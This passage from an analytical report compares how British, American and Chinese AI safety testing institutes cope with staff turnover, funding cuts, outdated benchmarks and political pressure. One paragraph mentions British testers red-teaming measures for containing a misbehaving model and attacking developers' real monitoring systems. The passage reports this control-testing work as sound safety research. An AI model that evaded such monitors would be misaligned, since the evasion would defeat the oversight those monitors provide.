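Most of the people who have led UK AISI and moved on have stayed in government, where ministers can still call on them. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was promoted to a senior AI job in the parent department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, has returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports. Jade Leung, the former chief technology officer, is now vice-chair of the institute and also advises the AI taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

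In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, cites family reasons for leaving to join a new non-profit research organisation near San Francisco. Irving will continue to advise the institute.

Irving had come from Google DeepMind expecting to give up most technical safety research, assuming it was easier inside a company. That was wrong. Some experiments need a company's computers and full access to its best models, but Irving found much more scope for independent work than expected. Bureaucratic obstacles also shrank as the institute gained more freedom by producing good results. Irving wrote this warmly while leaving and trying to recruit a successor, so the account probably understates the frustrations. Still, it suggests that interesting work can make up for part of the pay gap.

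A harder test will come in 2027, when the 24-month appointments of at least 15 senior staff end unless the government extends or replaces them.

The American centre has lost staff as well as directors, according to the Associated Press, which gives no numbers. In a small team, a few departures can end an area of work. For example, if only two people know how to set up the biology tests and both leave for Anthropic, the centre may have to start that work again.

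Permanent posts at Chinese institutes should be good at preventing staff turnover. CAICT's Wei Kai presented its safety benchmark at a forum in 2024 and was a vice-chair of TC260's new AI group in 2026, while the American centre has lacked such continuity in its leadership. But job security probably does more to retain people who write standards than skilled hackers, who have many other job offers. Contract staff and doctoral students do not have that security, and the membership of Shanghai AI Laboratory's team for severe risks changed a great deal between 2025 and 2026.

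### When the money stops

The American institute had a budget of $10 million in March 2024, and the centre that replaced it still gets $10 million a year. Since then, companies have released many more models, and the tests have become longer and more expensive. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It is awkward for a government to need this reminder from a company it is supposed to test. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent tester, and its models would benefit from a second assessment of hacking or biological risks. It may also prefer a friendly federal centre that can't block releases over a regulator that can.

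A ministry can still redirect an independent institute if it provides the funding. Britain's Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 as a national research institute, with work on health and the environment as well as defence. In 2025 Technology Secretary Peter Kyle directed it to concentrate on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. Staff alleged that he had threatened to withdraw its funding if it refused. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* reports that its chief executive then announced her departure. Shanghai AI Laboratory could face similar pressure because it also does research outside a ministry but depends heavily on one government for money.

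CAICT is better protected against this threat than the other institutes because it has so many customers, but the most important developers could stop seeing any benefit in working with it. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek was one of 17 companies that signed the industry alliance's safety commitments in December 2024, but it was missing from the expanded version in July 2025. DeepSeek may still use CAICT's tests, but its absence shows that a company with a strong enough reputation can leave the alliance's voluntary schemes without an obvious penalty.

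### When the tests go out of date

In mid-2025 Jeffrey Ding followed up in ChinAI on three Chinese safety benchmarks. CAICT was still publishing results every quarter, but SuperCLUE's benchmark and Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES, a test of models' values, had stalled. The laboratory had last updated FLAMES in December 2023, and the public ranking still showed results from that time.

Ding avoided calling the benchmarks abandoned. SuperCLUE had published a different security benchmark in December 2024 with the police's Third Research Institute, and developers can run an old test on their own models without help from its makers. It can also make sense to stop updating a benchmark. If every new model gets nearly full marks on FLAMES, engineers' time is better spent on a harder test. Shanghai AI Laboratory's severe-risk tests came out a few weeks after Ding's check, so the gap in updates was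 poor evidence that its researchers had lost interest in safety.

Regular updates can mislead in the opposite way. CAICT kept to its quarterly schedule in 2025 but left out most of the subjects its first benchmark had covered. Anyone who judged the programme by its number of publications would have missed the omission.

Written standards also go out of date. In January 2025, TC260 published a plan for AI safety standards based on the first version of its risk framework. It released the second version of the framework that September but hadn't updated the plan by April 2026, according to AI Safety in China. It released the third version five months later.

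The British testers have had to replace their methods as well as their questions. When they began studying how to contain a model that might misbehave, no developer had such protections in place, Irving writes, so one team built imaginary defences and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced real monitoring systems, which testers can now attack. An institute that had perfected the 2024 exercise and kept repeating it would have learned less and less about actual products.

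General methods last longer than individual tests. In late 2026 the American centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system helps people do something they couldn't otherwise do. According to NIST, the comment period runs until 22 February 2027. Today's models will be dated by the time the final version appears, but advice on choosing a fair comparison group should still be useful. The draft also shows that the centre still publishes advice on how to test models, though it no longer publishes results for many of them.

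### Organisations can outlast their skills

An address and a payroll show that an organisation has survived, but its skill has survived only if its staff can test the newest models for severe risks, spot results that make no sense and write harder tests when the old ones become too easy. The Japanese testers used that kind of skill when they questioned GLM-5.3's implausibly low first score, which a new team following the same manual might have published.

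By this standard, UK AISI has increased its skill despite losing its original name, department and director. Its technical staff has roughly tripled since May 2024. The American centre's record is mixed. It still had the skill to produce a detailed assessment of GLM-5.3 in September 2026, but a small team without a permanent leader could decline quickly. If that happened, the government would still have nuclear weapons specialists at its national laboratories, but they could not replace experts on viruses or browser security.

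CAICT will almost certainly exist in ten years, but it has not yet published a test of biological weapons risks or loss of control, and it may not have the skills to run one. Shanghai AI Laboratory also has a secure future, but it may have lost its biology and chemistry testers when Concordia AI did not take part in the 2026 update.

Skill can also last longer than the organisation that developed it. If the British government closed UK AISI, Shanghai AI Laboratory could still use the institute's free software, and most of the testers would find similar work elsewhere. The government would lose the secret tests, the staff with security clearance and the trust that companies need before they hand over unreleased models, all of which would take years to rebuild.

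China's institutes share people and ideas, which partly protects the country against such a loss. Shanghai AI Laboratory leads a working group on safety evaluation with 15 other members, including Huawei, Tencent, Tsinghua University and the Beijing academy. The group holds regular meetings and online technical seminars, so if one member shut its testing team, others would know at least some of its methods. This works best for ordinary safety tests, because the details of a virus test shouldn't be shared with a group that includes a law firm and a telecoms company.

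### The best case for each approach

A supporter of China's approach would argue that dangerous AI will be a problem for decades, so a country needs testers who keep working through elections and budget cuts. CAICT has laboratories, customers and a ministry that relies on its advice, and it doesn't need a famous director. It can also move staff from one new technology to the next, as it did from telephones to AI, and it kept testing AI when few politicians cared about the tests.

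Durability is a good reason to keep basic testing in an established institute. It is a weaker reason for severe-risk testing, where the main difficulty has been getting the work started. An institute whose survival is secure has less reason to change, as CAICT's narrow results in 2025 suggest. Durability also doesn't make an institute hire the right specialists, though it is valuable once they are there.

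The case for a new government team is that Britain's produced results quickly. UK AISI published severe-risk tests within six months of opening, and five months later American companies were letting it test models before release. It recruited good people by offering high pay, interesting work and direct access to ministers. If the most dangerous models are only a few years away, a 14-month head start could matter more than whether the team still exists in 2050.

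The American institute opened in the same month as the British one, with the same main task and equally voluntary access to models, but it took twice as long to publish its first results and is now short of money and leadership. Creating a new team was therefore not enough. Britain also gave its team far more money, and three successive prime ministers kept it going. A government that can't promise this kind of support for several years should be wary of copying the British model, because its best testers could leave quickly.

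### Can other countries copy China?

A country arguably doesn't need a CAICT or a registration law to follow China's example. Canada and France built their AI safety institutes from existing research bodies, as China did with CnAISDA. Much of the software and many test questions are free, and nobody needs permission to test an open-weight model. The computing can be cheap too, as the Japanese tests of GLM-5.3 showed. A ministry could choose three good universities, pay for some computing time and have its first results within a few months.

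A country that copied CnAISDA would certainly get some useful tests, but it would be copying the easiest part of China's approach. CnAISDA runs no tests itself, and its members had spent years acquiring laboratories, staff and industry contacts before they were listed on a joint website. A country without such institutions would have to build them, and would lose the time that China's approach is supposed to save. Hiring a central team, as Britain did, might then be quicker.

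Many countries have existing institutes they could build on. South Korea put its AI safety institute inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics and telecommunications research institute similar in many ways to CAICT. The United States could also make more use of outside institutes. NIST has an agreement with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, to operate new AI centres, including one on manufacturing productivity. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a permanent national laboratory in the Commerce Department alongside a stronger CAISI. If Congress paid for it, the laboratory could give the testers computers and colleagues that a $10 million centre can't afford.

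A testing academy depends less on compulsory registration than it might seem. Companies were already bringing CAICT their products before the CAC's rules on generative AI took effect in 2023. Another country could build a similar business on voluntary certificates. Purchasing rules would help, such as requiring hospitals and schools to buy only certified products.

Without registration, though, the academy would rarely see a model whose developer had something to hide. The CAC could add tests for severe risks to a system that companies already have to use, whereas a country with only voluntary tests would first have to pass a law requiring them, probably over the objections of the same developers.

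A country's market size affects whether companies will accept its testing requirements. Alibaba can't ignore China, and few large companies would give up the European Union. But a country of five million people that demanded a month of tests before every release might get new models later, or not at all. It would do better to recognise tests from a larger country and spend its own money on a few specialists who can check them. Those specialists could practise on open-weight models.
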